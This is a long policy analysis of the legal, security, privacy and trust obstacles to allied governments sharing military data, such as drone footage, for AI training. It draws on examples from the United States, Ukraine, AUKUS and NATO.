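In the United States, designated officials make the original decision that a fact is secret, such as how much detail a certain camera can pick out, and record it in a guide. Everyone else applies the guide, so an analyst marks a frame Secret if it reveals what the guide protects. According to an official notice cited in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026), hundreds of officials can make original decisions, and their old software leads to outdated documents, many errors and frequent over-classification.

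Another marking shows which foreigners may see the frame. NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals", bars release to any ally. REL TO, followed by country codes such as "USA, GBR, NOR", allows release only to the governments listed.

If the frames are NOFORN, someone has to ask the office that classified them to change the marking. A foreign disclosure officer then decides whether to release them, using a letter of delegation that lists what may go to each country. Under the national disclosure policy, a release must serve American aims and benefit the United States at least as much as the information is worth. The recipient must protect the material about as well as the United States does. The officer should also release no more than the purpose requires. This is hard to apply to training data because developers rarely know in advance which frames a model will need. Requests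 outside the policy go to a committee of several departments.

Intelligence agencies have separate rules that distinguish disclosure, in which a foreign official sees the material, from release, in which the official's government keeps a copy. Training a model inside the platform is closer to disclosure, at least until the finished model leaves the platform.

Norway also needs a security agreement with the United States. Under the usual terms, the recipient must respect private rights in the material, may not pass it to a third country without consent, and may use it only for the purpose for which it was given. Permission to study the frames might therefore not cover training a model on them.

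Finally, the files have to cross from one secret network to another. Staff first have to find them and convert them to a common format. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* notes that the US military stores its own drone video on several networks in different formats. The files then go through a guard, a controlled gateway that checks each file's label and format and looks for malware or hidden content.

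### Why a report is easier to release than a recording

Allies have long used such procedures for finished reports. Lin-Greenberg's central point is that AI needs raw data in bulk, which allies are much less used to exchanging.

The drone's frames reveal far more about the camera than a report would, even with the metadata removed. If a lorry known to be 7 metres long covers 70 pixels, each pixel covers 10 centimetres, so anyone who knows the lorry's length can work out how much detail the camera captured. Unlike a single frame, a set of 60,000 begins to show the camera's limits, such as the thickest haze through which it could still pick out a tank. Frames that analysts labelled "uncertain" also show where the camera stops being useful.

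Some allies do exchange raw intelligence. Byman (2025), in *U.S. Intelligence Sharing*, a study for the American think tank CSIS based on more than 35 interviews, quotes a former intelligence official who valued the practice because agencies could "check each other's homework". But an officer can consider a few intercepted messages one at a time, whereas reviewing the drone's 60,000 frames at ten seconds each would take 167 hours, about a month's work. A collection the size of Ukraine's five million frames would take one person nearly eight years.

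### When several states own the data

Under originator control, a state that receives information may not pass it on without the supplier's consent. The rule is easy to apply to a report from one government, but a pooled dataset can go in full only to states that every supplier has approved.

Suppose three countries supply 100,000 frames:

| Supplier | Frames | Approved recipients |
|---|---|---|
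| United States | 60,000 | Britain, Australia |
| Britain | 30,000 | United States, Australia, Norway |
| Norway | 10,000 | United States, Britain |

Only the United States and Britain may have the whole pool. Australia may have 90,000 frames and Norway 40,000, including its own. If a model trained on the whole pool carries the restrictions on all its training data, Norway may not receive it, even though Norwegian frames helped to train it. Australia may not have the 10,000 Norwegian frames, so it may not receive the model either, although it could receive one trained on the other 90,000.

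Adding a recipient later requires every supplier's agreement. If each supplier independently agrees 90% of the time, all five out of five will agree 59% of the time, and all ten out of ten 35% of the time. Allies often follow one another's lead, so the true odds may be better, but the release would still be stopped if even one supplier firmly refused.

Officials also need to know whose consent to seek. Byman cites a senior British intelligence official's remark that people who read joint American and British signals intelligence seldom know which country produced it. If developers merged image collections in the same way, nobody could tell later whose permission each frame needed, so each frame should keep a label naming its owner.

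### Harmless frames that become secret together

Officials can classify a collection even if no item in it is secret by itself, a practice called classification by compilation. The 2009 American executive order on classification allows this when the combined items reveal a connection that meets the test for secrecy and isn't apparent from the separate items.

The times at which a drone recorded its frames are a good example. Suppose an opponent wants to know whether the drone watches a certain road between two and four in the morning. If recordings were spread evenly over the day, the chance that none of n independent recordings fell in that two-hour window would be

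(22/24)^n

With ten recordings, there is a 42% chance that the window is empty by coincidence, so an empty window is weak evidence. With 100, the chance is about one in 6,000, and the opponent can be fairly sure that the drone is regularly elsewhere at that hour, which no single recording would reveal.

A training set is a compilation by design, and splitting it into small batches doesn't help if the recipient can recombine them. A disclosure officer would need to know what colleagues had already released to the same ally, and perhaps what was already public. Replacing the times with codes that only the owner can read would hide this particular pattern and still let allies trace tampered frames.

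### Is a model trained on secret data itself secret?

MIT Technology Review (2026) first reported the Pentagon's plan to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, companies' language models had answered questions in classified settings without being trained on the material. According to The Decoder, the department intended to start with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, and see how well the models performed before using classified data. By September 2026 the department was running commercial models from several companies on its classified systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). There is no public sign that training on classified data has begun.

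The 2009 order does not mention trained models, but it requires anyone "generating in new form" information that is already classified to carry over the original markings. An official could reasonably apply this rule to a model that repeats a passage from a secret report. The rule is harder to apply to a detector that only draws boxes around launchers, because the boxes may reveal nothing about the camera that took its training images.

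It would be sensible to classify a model by what someone holding it could learn from it. But officials can't read through a file of weights and cross out the secret parts, as they can with a document. They could have specialists try to extract the training data, though a failed attempt would not prove that nobody else could succeed. A cautious officer will therefore give the model the highest classification of anything it was trained on, and a few NOFORN frames among a million could keep it from every ally.

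Secrets can also leak inside one country's forces. daily.dev's summary of the MIT Technology Review report gives the example of a model revealing an operative's identity to a military user who isn't cleared to know it, and says experts consider this harder to prevent than a leak to the public internet. A coalition headquarters would have the same problem between nationalities. For example, a Danish officer might ask an innocent question and get an answer based on a report that no Dane may read.

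One way to avoid this problem is to keep the secrets out of the model. Fortune (2026) describes government systems in which a commercial language model looks up sensitive documents in a separate, secured library instead of being trained on them. Allies could use the same model, each with its own national library, and the software could check each user's permissions before opening a document. Each answer would still need a marking based on the documents used. This method doesn't work for an image detector, which has to learn from the frames themselves.

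### Who owns the recording?

Even a government that wants to release a recording may not own all the rights to it. Lin-Greenberg reports that contractors treat much of the data from the sensors and weapons they build as proprietary, and that they have to "unlock" it before anyone can analyse it or feed it into another system.

American procurement rules generally tie the government's rights in technical information to who paid for development. If the government paid for everything, it can usually share the information freely, subject to secrecy and export law. If the government and the contractor split the cost, the government can share the information with allied governments for government purposes but not for commercial use, so a Norwegian company that wanted to sell its detector might need the contractor's permission. If the contractor paid, the government can share much less, although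 it may give a foreign government some information for evaluation. These rules mainly concern information like designs and manuals, and the contract determines whether they also restrict a camera's recordings. Even a government that owns the recordings may need the contractor's software to read them.

Kot, Burling Nebe and Taddeo (2025), in *Ethical, legal, and social challenges of data economy in defence*, reviewed the published policies of NATO and of the countries that belong to NATO or the Five Eyes. They found that only Germany, Britain and the United States had policies giving the state some control over battlefield data. Germany's policy covers a single combat aircraft programme. Britain requires contractors to share data from their tests, but does not specify whether anyone may use it to develop AI. The United States has a policy of using such data for AI, but unresolved questions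 about intellectual property severely weaken it.

Kot and colleagues compare battlefield data to a club's facilities, because one more member can use the data without leaving less for the others, but whoever holds it can keep people out. They conclude that defence ministries should decide who gets access, since companies may have little reason to share. In their example, a drone company logs how enemy jamming affects its aircraft, and other developers could use those logs to build more reliable drones. But the company may have paid to collect the logs, and an ally's drone maker could be its main competitor, so a ministry that wants the logs should expect to pay.

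Ownership of the underlying model can also limit what an ally receives. After a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms that barred certain uses, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models by September. If it had trained an Anthropic model on secret data, it would still have owned the data, but it would probably have needed to repeat the training on another company's model. An ally that received such a model could also depend on a licence from a company it had no contract with.

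### Could officials release more?

Bill Streilein, then chief technology officer of the Pentagon's AI office, said in June 2024 that classification remained a barrier to sharing data with foreign partners. He called it "more of a policy challenge" than a technical one (Vergun, 2024, *DOD, Partners Find Data Sharing Challenging*). Officials were discussing how to separate the parts of a dataset that need special protection from the parts they could share unchanged.

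Byman finds that American officials often default to marking information NOFORN even when sharing it would not expose highly sensitive sources or methods. Agencies apply different standards. Officers can face harsh penalties for releasing something by mistake but are unlikely to face comparable ones for wrongly refusing, so refusing is safer for them even when it is worse for the alliance.

Byman proposes using NOFORN less often with allies outside the Five Eyes and hiring more people to handle releases. The US government has already created a group to make it easier to release Secret-level information to 14 countries, including the United States itself, Japan and Norway. Using NOFORN less would spare Norway the first request in the example above, but a disclosure officer would still have to approve the release of the 60,000 frames.

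Another remedy is to prepare material for release from the start. Intelligence analysts often write a second version of a report that omits sensitive details so that allies may read it. A drone's software could likewise save a second copy of each frame at lower resolution and without metadata. Saving these copies would be much cheaper than paying someone to clean the archive years later, though a model trained on them may miss small or distant targets.

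Automatic tagging could reduce the work of review. Suppose 1% of five million frames are sensitive, and a program flags 99% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. People would then have to check 297,000 frames instead of five million, which at ten seconds each would take 825 hours instead of about 13,900. But the program would also miss 500 sensitive frames. Human reviewers make mistakes too, so a fair comparison would require measuring how many they miss.

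In October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg gave the Pentagon six months to start a small pilot of an Air Force system that uses AI to help manage classification. In his memo, Feinberg complained of errors "trapping vital data in stovepipes", much the same problem that Streilein had described two years earlier. If the pilot succeeds, the system will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions. That could make markings more consistent, but it would not by itself determine what each ally may receive.

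Josh Wallin, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that most information probably isn't sensitive enough for a misclassification to matter much. Wallin also warned that AI could make mistakes faster, that an opponent could piece together a secret from many small releases, and that allies with weak cyber security might receive material sooner.

In practice, the United States may have become more restrictive about sharing. An official from another Five Eyes country said that American data-sharing had declined over the past year, according to The News International's *US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth restricts military ties with Canada in classified* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. The official was referring to data in general, and there are no public figures on training data.

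Security officers have a serious objection to all these remedies: a government that refuses to share today can agree next month, but it can't get back 60,000 frames once it has handed them over. Leaked recordings could help an opponent hide from the camera that made them for as long as it stays in service, whereas a leaked report usually gives away a few findings that soon go out of date. Byman accepts that China and Russia are much better at penetrating allied services than the terrorist groups that were the priority after 2001, and that some security violations are likely if the United States relaxes its rules.

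Waiting can also do irreversible harm if Norway has to fight with a detector that was never trained on the vehicles it faces. The objection is much weaker for images from retired cameras, or for frames reduced to a quality that opponents already know the camera can achieve, so officials could release those first. For recordings that would expose a camera still in use, the United States could let Norwegian developers train on American computers. It would then only have to decide whether to release the finished model, although it still has no reliable way to check what secrets the weights contain.

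## How do privacy law and the laws of war apply to shared military data?

Governments can agree on who may have a recording without asking the people who appear in it. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* notes that Ukraine's drone videos show attacks on soldiers. Such footage can also show prisoners, the dead and nearby civilians. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which relays a New York Times report, says the Avengers Labs archive also contains audio and text. If that includes intercepted calls, the calls could identify people far more easily than aerial images.

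Armies also collect facial images and fingerprints. Ukraine has used Clearview AI, a commercial facial-recognition system, to screen people at checkpoints and identify the dead, according to Herranz's *Battlefield Data for AI*. Military data also includes records of a state's own personnel, such as a drone pilot's recorded voice or a wounded soldier's medical file.

How easily someone can be identified from a picture depends on its detail and on what else the viewer knows. At 10 centimetres per pixel, a face is about two pixels wide and nobody could recognise it. But someone who knew when and where the picture was taken, and which unit was there, might still work out who the person was.

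### Where European data protection law stops

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about any identifiable living person, whatever their nationality. It does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, chiefly national security, or to what member states do under the EU's common foreign and security policy. The EU's Court of Justice reads the first exclusion narrowly. It held in 2021 that a public body's activity is excluded only if it is intended to safeguard national security. The GDPR therefore probably covers the Danish army's payroll records but not its targeting files. Even where the GDPR applies, a member state can pass laws that restrict people's rights under it for defence purposes.

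Britain's version of the GDPR has an exemption that anyone handling data can use when national security or defence requires it. The exemption can remove most duties, including the limits on sending data abroad, but the processing must still have a lawful basis. MI5, MI6 and GCHQ follow a separate part of the Data Protection Act 2018, which lets them send personal data abroad when this is necessary and proportionate for their statutory work. A minister can also certify that national security requires an exemption from many of the other rules. The same video could fall under different rules depending on whether the defence ministry or GCHQ holds it.

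Human rights law has no general exception for defence. The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain, Ukraine and every EU member but not the United States, protects private life. States can limit that right if the limit has a basis in law and is necessary. They can also suspend parts of the convention in wartime.

The convention's protection of people abroad is less clear. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights let two people who lived outside Britain complain about British interception of their messages, because it took place in Britain. The court's position on combat has shifted. In 2021 it held that Russia had no jurisdiction over people caught up in the active fighting in Georgia, but in 2025 it found Russia responsible for its attacks in Ukraine. It has not decided whether filming someone from a drone is enough to bring them under the convention.

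The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI products by risk, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Mondaq's *When Commercial Drones Go To Work* explains that a system sold for both military and civilian use is therefore not automatically exempt, and that a defence company can't use the exclusion to cover everything it makes.

### When a company does the training

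Ukraine's foreign partners are mostly sending companies to train AI models on its data, and a company can't assume that a defence ministry's exemption from EU privacy law covers it. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that phone companies stayed subject to that law when governments ordered them to keep or hand over records for national security. By analogy, a Danish contractor that only follows its ministry's instructions has a fair argument that it shares the ministry's exemption, while a company building a product to sell has a weaker one. Training in Kyiv would not exempt the company, since the GDPR applies to companies established in the EU wherever they process data.

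The legal position is clearer once a company sells the product for civilian use. When the British government signed its partnership with Ukraine, it said that the buried-cable sensor that guards military bases, which uses Ukrainian data, could later protect airports, prisons, railways and energy plants. At a base, the company can rely on the defence exemption where it needs to. An airport operator would normally have to follow the ordinary British privacy rules, and a prison the rules for law enforcement. The cable senses footsteps and doesn't record faces, but its readings could become personal data if the operator matched them with camera footage or door-pass records.

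If the company sold the sensor to a Dutch railway, the AI Act would apply as well. Its requirements would depend on whether the sensor counts as high-risk. Recent amendments make that less likely for a system that only assists staff and whose failure would not endanger anyone. According to Mondaq, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

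A maker of a high-risk system has to account for where its training data came from, how it was labelled, and why any personal data in it was originally collected. That would be difficult for a company that trained on Ukraine's platform, where it cannot copy the data and may see little of it. Ukraine would have to supply the documentation, and its ministry may not want to do so during a war.

Some footage reaches the market with no public account of its origin. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the American company Enabled Intelligence offers over 500,000 hours of drone video from the war. That is roughly 9,000 times the length of Ukraine's five million frames if they ran as video. Herranz reports that the company has suggested uses in commercial delivery and did not reveal its source when the news site DefenseScoop asked.

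### Does a trained model contain personal data?

If a model counts as personal data, everyone in Europe who runs it for civilian purposes has duties under the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed this in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, because the weights may have "absorbed" some of that data. A regulator should accept that a model is anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely:

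- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set from the model
- that someone could get such data by querying it, deliberately or by accident

The regulator should consider every means anyone is reasonably likely to use, and should look for evidence that the model resists attacks. The opinion mentions membership inference as one such attack. A detector that draws boxes around tanks has a good chance of passing. A model that recognises voices from intercepted calls would fail, because its purpose is to identify the people it was trained on.

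A Danish rescue service might want to use an American model, built to find soldiers under trees, to look for lost hikers. If the model still holds personal data, the EDPB expects the service to check that the developer did not train it unlawfully. The service should ask where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a breach, and should check more thoroughly when its own use carries more risk. It could do little of this if the training data were secret, and it could not establish the source of the half-million hours of unexplained footage.

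In the EDPB's opinion, the GDPR does not apply to running a model that has been shown to be anonymous, even if it was trained unlawfully. This is sensible for the people in the data, who are no longer exposed, but it also lets a developer train unlawfully abroad and still sell the model in Europe, provided no one can extract personal data from it. The opinion guides regulators case by case and does not bind courts.

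Later developments have made the test more favourable to sharing. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case between the EU's data protection supervisor and its bank-resolution board, that data whose names have been replaced by codes may be personal for the body that holds the key but not for someone who receives the data without the key. The EDPB followed this approach in draft guidelines in July 2026. Under these guidelines, the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another (Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026).

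The ministry may be able to use its unit records to link a frame on Ukraine's platform to a named soldier. A Danish company that sees only the image cannot, so the frame could be anonymous for the company, but only if the company acts independently. If it were processing the frames on the ministry's behalf, they would be personal data for both.

EU governments also want to amend the GDPR itself. The Council, which represents them, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the position keeps the definition of personal data and adds an article on coded data that reflects the 2025 ruling. But according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, the Austrian campaign group noyb objects that identifiers such as user numbers would regularly fall outside the law, and that another new article would make using personal data for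 AI generally lawful, without consent.

If noyb is right about the second article, a defence start-up would find it much easier to justify training on pictures of people. But the European Parliament has not adopted its position, so none of this is law yet.

### Sending personal data to an ally with different rules

The GDPR restricts sending personal data out of the EU, not bringing it in. It would not stop a Danish company from using footage already in Kyiv, but it could stop the company from sending Danish recordings to a partner in Texas.

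The EU's Court of Justice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States in 2015 and again in 2020, in cases that arose from complaints by Max Schrems. In the second case, the court found that American surveillance laws let agencies collect more data than was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective way to challenge the collection in court. In 2023, Bogdanov treated the dispute as an obstacle to cooperation on AI among allies.

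The present arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. It relies on an American executive order that sets up a special court for complaints and limits surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025 against a challenge by the French politician Philippe Latombe, who appealed. The framework also depends partly on American oversight bodies. One of them, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, lost its quorum in January 2025 when the Trump administration removed some of its members.

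The framework covers only companies that sign up to it, so a European army could not use it to send video to the Pentagon. Exchanges between armies for national security mostly fall outside the GDPR, but national and human rights law still apply and can be strict. In 2020 Germany's constitutional court held that the constitution protects foreigners abroad from German surveillance of their communications, and it set conditions for passing the results to foreign agencies. A year later the European Court of Human Rights found fault with Sweden's interception law, partly because it did not require officials to consider people's privacy before giving material to foreign partners.

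Both cases concerned communications, so they apply most directly to intercepted calls. Officials cannot weigh the privacy of each person in a million recordings, just as they cannot check every frame for secrets. This gives a cautious European agency a reason to refuse to share bulk data while continuing to send reports. Its American partner might see this as obstruction, since American law gives foreigners abroad much less privacy protection.

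### Prisoners, the dead and people who surrender

The laws of war protect some people in combat footage even where privacy law does not. The Third Geneva Convention requires the state that holds prisoners of war to protect them from insults and "public curiosity". Training a model on a closed platform does not expose a prisoner to public curiosity, but a company would do so if it used the prisoner's picture in a sales brochure. A licence should therefore forbid publishing sample frames in which anyone is recognisable.

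The labels carry a more serious risk. The laws of war forbid attacking a soldier who is clearly surrendering. If an analyst gives a man with his hands up the same "infantry" label as thousands of armed soldiers, the model learns to report them all as infantry. Herranz points out that words like "hostile" and "civilian" record a judgement made under pressure, and suggests storing with each label how confident the observer was and whether anyone disputes it.

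The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol binds Britain and Denmark, and the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. A British reviewer who could not see how Ukraine had labelled surrendering soldiers in its training data would have to test the finished model to find out how it classifies them.

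The GDPR does not protect the dead, although Denmark extends its protection for ten years after death. The Geneva Conventions require the parties to a conflict to search for the dead, prevent people from robbing the bodies and record anything that might identify them. Footage may be the only record of how a missing soldier died, and it may also be evidence of a crime. Preparing frames for training usually means cropping and compressing them and removing the time and place, which an investigator needs. Herranz therefore wants an authority to examine footage of people first, keep an untouched original and make a separate copy for training. This would be cheap because storage costs little compared with labelling.

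### Should data be tracked like a weapon?

Herranz's essay responds to an MIT Technology Review report on the market for Ukrainian drone data. Herranz accepts that Ukraine had good reason to collect the footage, but argues that military necessity is not "a perpetual commercial license". The essay proposes licences that cover everything made from the data, including fine-tuned weights and any synthetic images a model generates. Each product would carry a record of its origin and need renewed authorisation whenever it moved to a new setting, such as from a base to a prison. Herranz runs a company that sells training data and could gain from rules that burden less careful competitors.

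This would treat battlefield data much as states already treat missiles, which carry serial numbers and cannot be resold without the supplier's consent. The comparison is weakest at inspection, because an inspector can count the missiles in a warehouse but cannot prove that nobody has copied a file. Models that leave a closed platform are easier to track than files, because there are far fewer of them and the platform's owner sees each one leave.

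Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* calls for privacy safeguards in a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. It also warns that ordinary people's data could be used to train a lethal system without their knowledge.

The military reply is that Ukraine is fighting for survival and cannot wait. When Mykhailo Fedorov opened the data to allies, he said, "We must outperform Russia in every technological cycle," according to Lawfare. An interviewee in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* says Ukraine has no rules limiting military AI because it needs weapons that work, and calls this "almost an official position". Ukraine is now drafting an AI law to match the EU's. ZN.UA's *The shield must be cheaper than the sword* (2026) objects that the European rules were written for uses such as music recommendations and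 loan applications.

The EU's act exempts purely military systems, which weakens that objection. The argument from speed is stronger, because drone footage goes out of date so quickly that a month of legal review could take up most of a dataset's useful life. But this is mainly an argument against reviewing every transfer separately. Ukraine could agree labelling rules and a ban on publishing faces once for the whole platform, without making engineers wait any longer. Military necessity is also a poor argument for civilian resale, since a delay in supplying an airport's sensor doesn't affect the front line. It doesn't excuse attacking people who surrender either, because the states that wrote the rules against this had already taken military necessity into account.

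### What blurring and selective release cost

Blurring faces reduces a model's accuracy only slightly when the model is trained to recognise something else. Kaiyu Yang and colleagues blurred the faces in ImageNet, then trained and tested classifiers on the blurred images. Overall accuracy fell by about one percentage point at most, though it fell more for some objects close to the face. The loss would probably be even smaller for a model that detects tanks.

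Blurring whole bodies hides whether someone is carrying a rifle or holding up their hands. A model trained on these images may also learn to identify people by the blur, and so miss them in the field, where images are not blurred.

Leaving out every frame that shows civilians could do the most harm. If an ally has 100,000 frames and withholds the 8,000 that show civilians, the partner loses only 8% of the frames but all the examples of people it must not attack. Suppose a model trained on the remaining frames is used in a town with 1,000 civilians and 50 soldiers, and finds 45 of the soldiers. If it would have mistaken 2% of the civilians for soldiers with the full data, it would have raised 20 false alarms, and 69% of its alerts would have been right. If the missing examples raise that error to 10%, it raises 100 false alarms, and only 31% of its alerts are right. These error rates are invented,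 but they illustrate how protecting civilians' privacy in the training data could endanger other civilians. A company head quoted by Fakti.bg put the rate of false signals for a model trained on Ukraine's platform at under 5%, but did not specify what counted as a false signal or how many were civilians.

Removing coordinates and exact times is usually a better trade-off, because a detector rarely needs them and, in low-resolution footage, they help identify someone more than a face does. Ukraine's delay in releasing frames barely reduces the usefulness of tank pictures, but it could make pictures of a new drone useless.

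## Which allies trust each other enough to share?

A government may be legally allowed to give an ally a recording but still refuse because it doesn't trust the ally with it. Distrust can involve several fears, and a measure that eases one may not ease the others.

An ally may have spies in its ranks. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* describes this American worry about South Vietnam, where secrets would have leaked even if the leaders had been entirely loyal. Strong allies are vulnerable too. Konkel and DiMolfetta (2026) report in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says* that attackers recently used AI to penetrate American and Canadian systems.

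The ally may also use the material for its own ends. Turkey may have done this when it targeted Kurdish forces in Syria. Other allies fear that the United States will do the same. In November 2025, CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it believed American strikes on the boats broke international law. By then the strikes had killed 83 people, according to WBUR's *What the U.S. loses when our allies stop sharing intelligence* (2025). President Trump said each boat destroyed saved 25,000 American lives.

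Some allies may have little to share in return. Ryseff (2020) argues in *The United States Can Only Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies* that a close partner in military AI has to be useful as well as trustworthy. Iceland is a loyal NATO member but has no army, so it has little military data to offer.

Finally, an ally may later cut off access, leaving its partner with drones that depend on a model it can no longer update. This fear conflicts with the first two, because a supplier worried about leaks or misuse will want to give access that it can withdraw, while a partner worried about a cut-off will want its own copy.

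### When reciprocal exchange holds together

Allies can reduce some of these fears by exchanging data in regular batches, so that each has something to lose by cheating. Game theorists call this a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose two allies swap labelled images every month. A partner's batch is worth b to the ally that receives it, and sending a batch costs the sender c, mostly in what it reveals about the sensors. Write q for the chance that another round will follow. An ally that keeps its side of the bargain can expect to gain, over all the rounds,

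(b − c) / (1 − q)

An ally that takes its partner's batch and sends nothing gains b once, after which the partner stops. Honest exchange is therefore at least as good as cheating if

q ≥ c / b

If an ally gains 5 from receiving a batch and loses 2 by sending one, honest exchange is worth at least as much as cheating only when the chance of another round is at least 40%. At 80%, honest exchange is worth 15 and cheating is worth 5. At 30%, honest exchange is worth about 4.3, so cheating is the better choice.

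Cheating can still pay when the allies expect to continue:

- **The partner may not notice.** An ally could send dull frames and keep its best ones. If its partner takes six months to find out, the condition becomes q⁶ ≥ c / b, and the allies need an 86% chance of continuing each month.
- **One ally may gain much less than the other.** If the United States gets a batch worth only 2.2 for one that costs it 2, it needs a 91% chance.
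- **A single misuse may be very valuable.** If an ally could use one batch to win something worth 30, such as a strike on an enemy of its own, the chance has to be at least 90%.
- **Both may know when the exchange will end.** Neither then has a reason to contribute to the last round, which removes the threat that kept them honest in the round before, and so on back to the start.

Allies can improve these odds by sending small batches, which limits what anyone can gain from a single betrayal, and by testing each batch on arrival. They can also make sharing the default, as Britain and the United States did in their 1946 agreement on intercepted communications. The agreement, which Lin-Greenberg describes, required each side to supply its raw intercepts "continuously, currently, and without request", so an official who held something back was breaking a rule.

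Reciprocity does little to protect shared material from spies, who can steal it from an ally that shares honestly. It can also fail by accident. If Norway sends a batch of poorly labelled data and Denmark mistakes this for cheating, Denmark could end an exchange that benefited both countries. It would do better to ask Norway first, or to hold back a single batch.

### What each circle has produced

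Public records suggest that the smaller circles have shared more sensitive material.

| Circle | Used or tried | Announced or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Two governments | Test ranges, research data, exchanges of staff | A British-American partnership on AI and autonomy |
| Five Eyes | Data for an American drone-video project, joint control software | Little in public |
| AUKUS | Algorithms for finding submarines, images and sensor data from drone trials | The same algorithms on British aircraft, equipment for undersea drones |
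| NATO | A shared wartime network, common file formats | Wider data sharing for AI |
| AI Partnership for Defense | Meetings on good practice | Possible joint work on combining data |

Many of the bilateral tools predate the current interest in AI. Stanley-Lockman points out that the United States had procurement agreements with 26 countries that let the two sides add a data exchange annex, which lists the technical information each may send the other. The two sides could start with software methods and add sensor data once they trusted each other more. An American-Israeli annex from 1970 already covered software development. But an annex only permits an exchange, and contractors often own the data. The tools also leave out some important partners, since as of 2021 the United States had no agreement on shared testing with Japan, South Korea or India.

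New bilateral agreements often start with something uncontroversial. The American partnership with Singapore concentrated on disaster relief. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reported a more ambitious British-American partnership in September, though so far it has only been announced. It is meant to bring together the two defence ministries' AI offices to work on systems that can operate together at sea and in the air.

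The Five Eyes countries have shared data for Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone video. In a 2018 exercise in Australia, they also tested software meant to let one operator control 17 uncrewed vehicles. Four of the five countries supplied components for the software.

AUKUS has the clearest example of allies using one another's sensitive data in a military AI system. All three members fly the P-8, an aircraft that hunts submarines by dropping floating listening devices called sonobuoys. They jointly developed algorithms that process sounds from any member's buoys. Breaking Defense's *P-8 trilateral algorithm to hit field this year* (2024) explains that this takes unusual trust, even among the Five Eyes, because the recordings show what a country can hear, where it has put its buoys and which submarines it is following.

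The title of that article was too optimistic. The algorithms first flew on an Australian P-8 in July 2025, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements*. In June 2026 a British minister told Parliament that they were still only "planned to be flown" on British aircraft. Britain was, however, receiving data and lessons from its partners' use of them (UK Ministry of Defence, *Boeing P-8*, 2026). The Australian government says the algorithms find submarines faster than human operators could alone, but gives no figures. It is unclear whether the three countries pooled recordings to train the algorithms or only share them in use.

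A month before that first flight, Dean and Nason (2025), in *AUKUS Pillar II Is Failing in Its Mission*, had called the technology strand of AUKUS "a solution in search of a problem". The flight and the drone trials of 2026 answer part of that criticism. In the trials, a shared command hub passed sensor data between the three forces in near real time. The strand's first "signature project", announced in May 2026, will supply sensors, weapons and other equipment for undersea drones from 2027. It has done less to answer the criticism so far. ExecutiveGov's *AUKUS Partners Advance Submarine Program, Launch First Pillar II Signature Project* reports that each country will first develop its own equipment to fit the others' vehicles, and that joint development will come later.

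The AI Partnership for Defense has produced much less. The Pentagon started it in 2020 as a forum for friendly defence ministries. C4ISRNET reported early on that members would not develop AI systems jointly, expected to meet three times a year, and might in a few years consider building a tool to combine their data. The eleventh meeting took place on 25 June 2025, according to CDAO (2025), the Pentagon's AI office, whereas three a year would have meant about 14 by then. The 16 member institutions were still exchanging good practice, and there is no public sign of a meeting since. There is no evidence that the forum has led to a shared dataset, though it may have helped officials get to know one another.

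NATO has shown that a large group of countries can share operational data when it has to. In Afghanistan, forces from more than three dozen countries started with separate networks and no shared view of the battlefield. NATO planners wrote sharing agreements and built the Afghan Mission Network, which later served as the basis for a permanent system. The network carried information for people to use rather than bulk data for training models.

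NATO's 2021 AI strategy set out principles such as lawfulness, reliability and traceability. But the alliance cannot enforce AI standards on its members, and sharing data between their systems remains difficult, according to CSIS's *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*. NATO's latest progress has come from working with OpenAI. NATO operators built and used AI agents in an exercise with the company's help, Tucker (2026) reported in November in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*. Members can use such a tool together without giving one another any data.

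Trust only partly explains these results. The AUKUS partners had the same aircraft and the same task, so each could immediately use what the others sent. A group of 16 defence ministries with different equipment would have struggled to do this even with complete trust.

### How confidence has changed since 2025

In March 2025 the United States suspended intelligence support to Ukraine for about a week. The Trump administration wanted Ukraine to commit to peace talks, and it resumed support when Ukraine accepted a proposed ceasefire. The pause showed other allies that Washington was willing to withhold intelligence to pressure a partner during a war.

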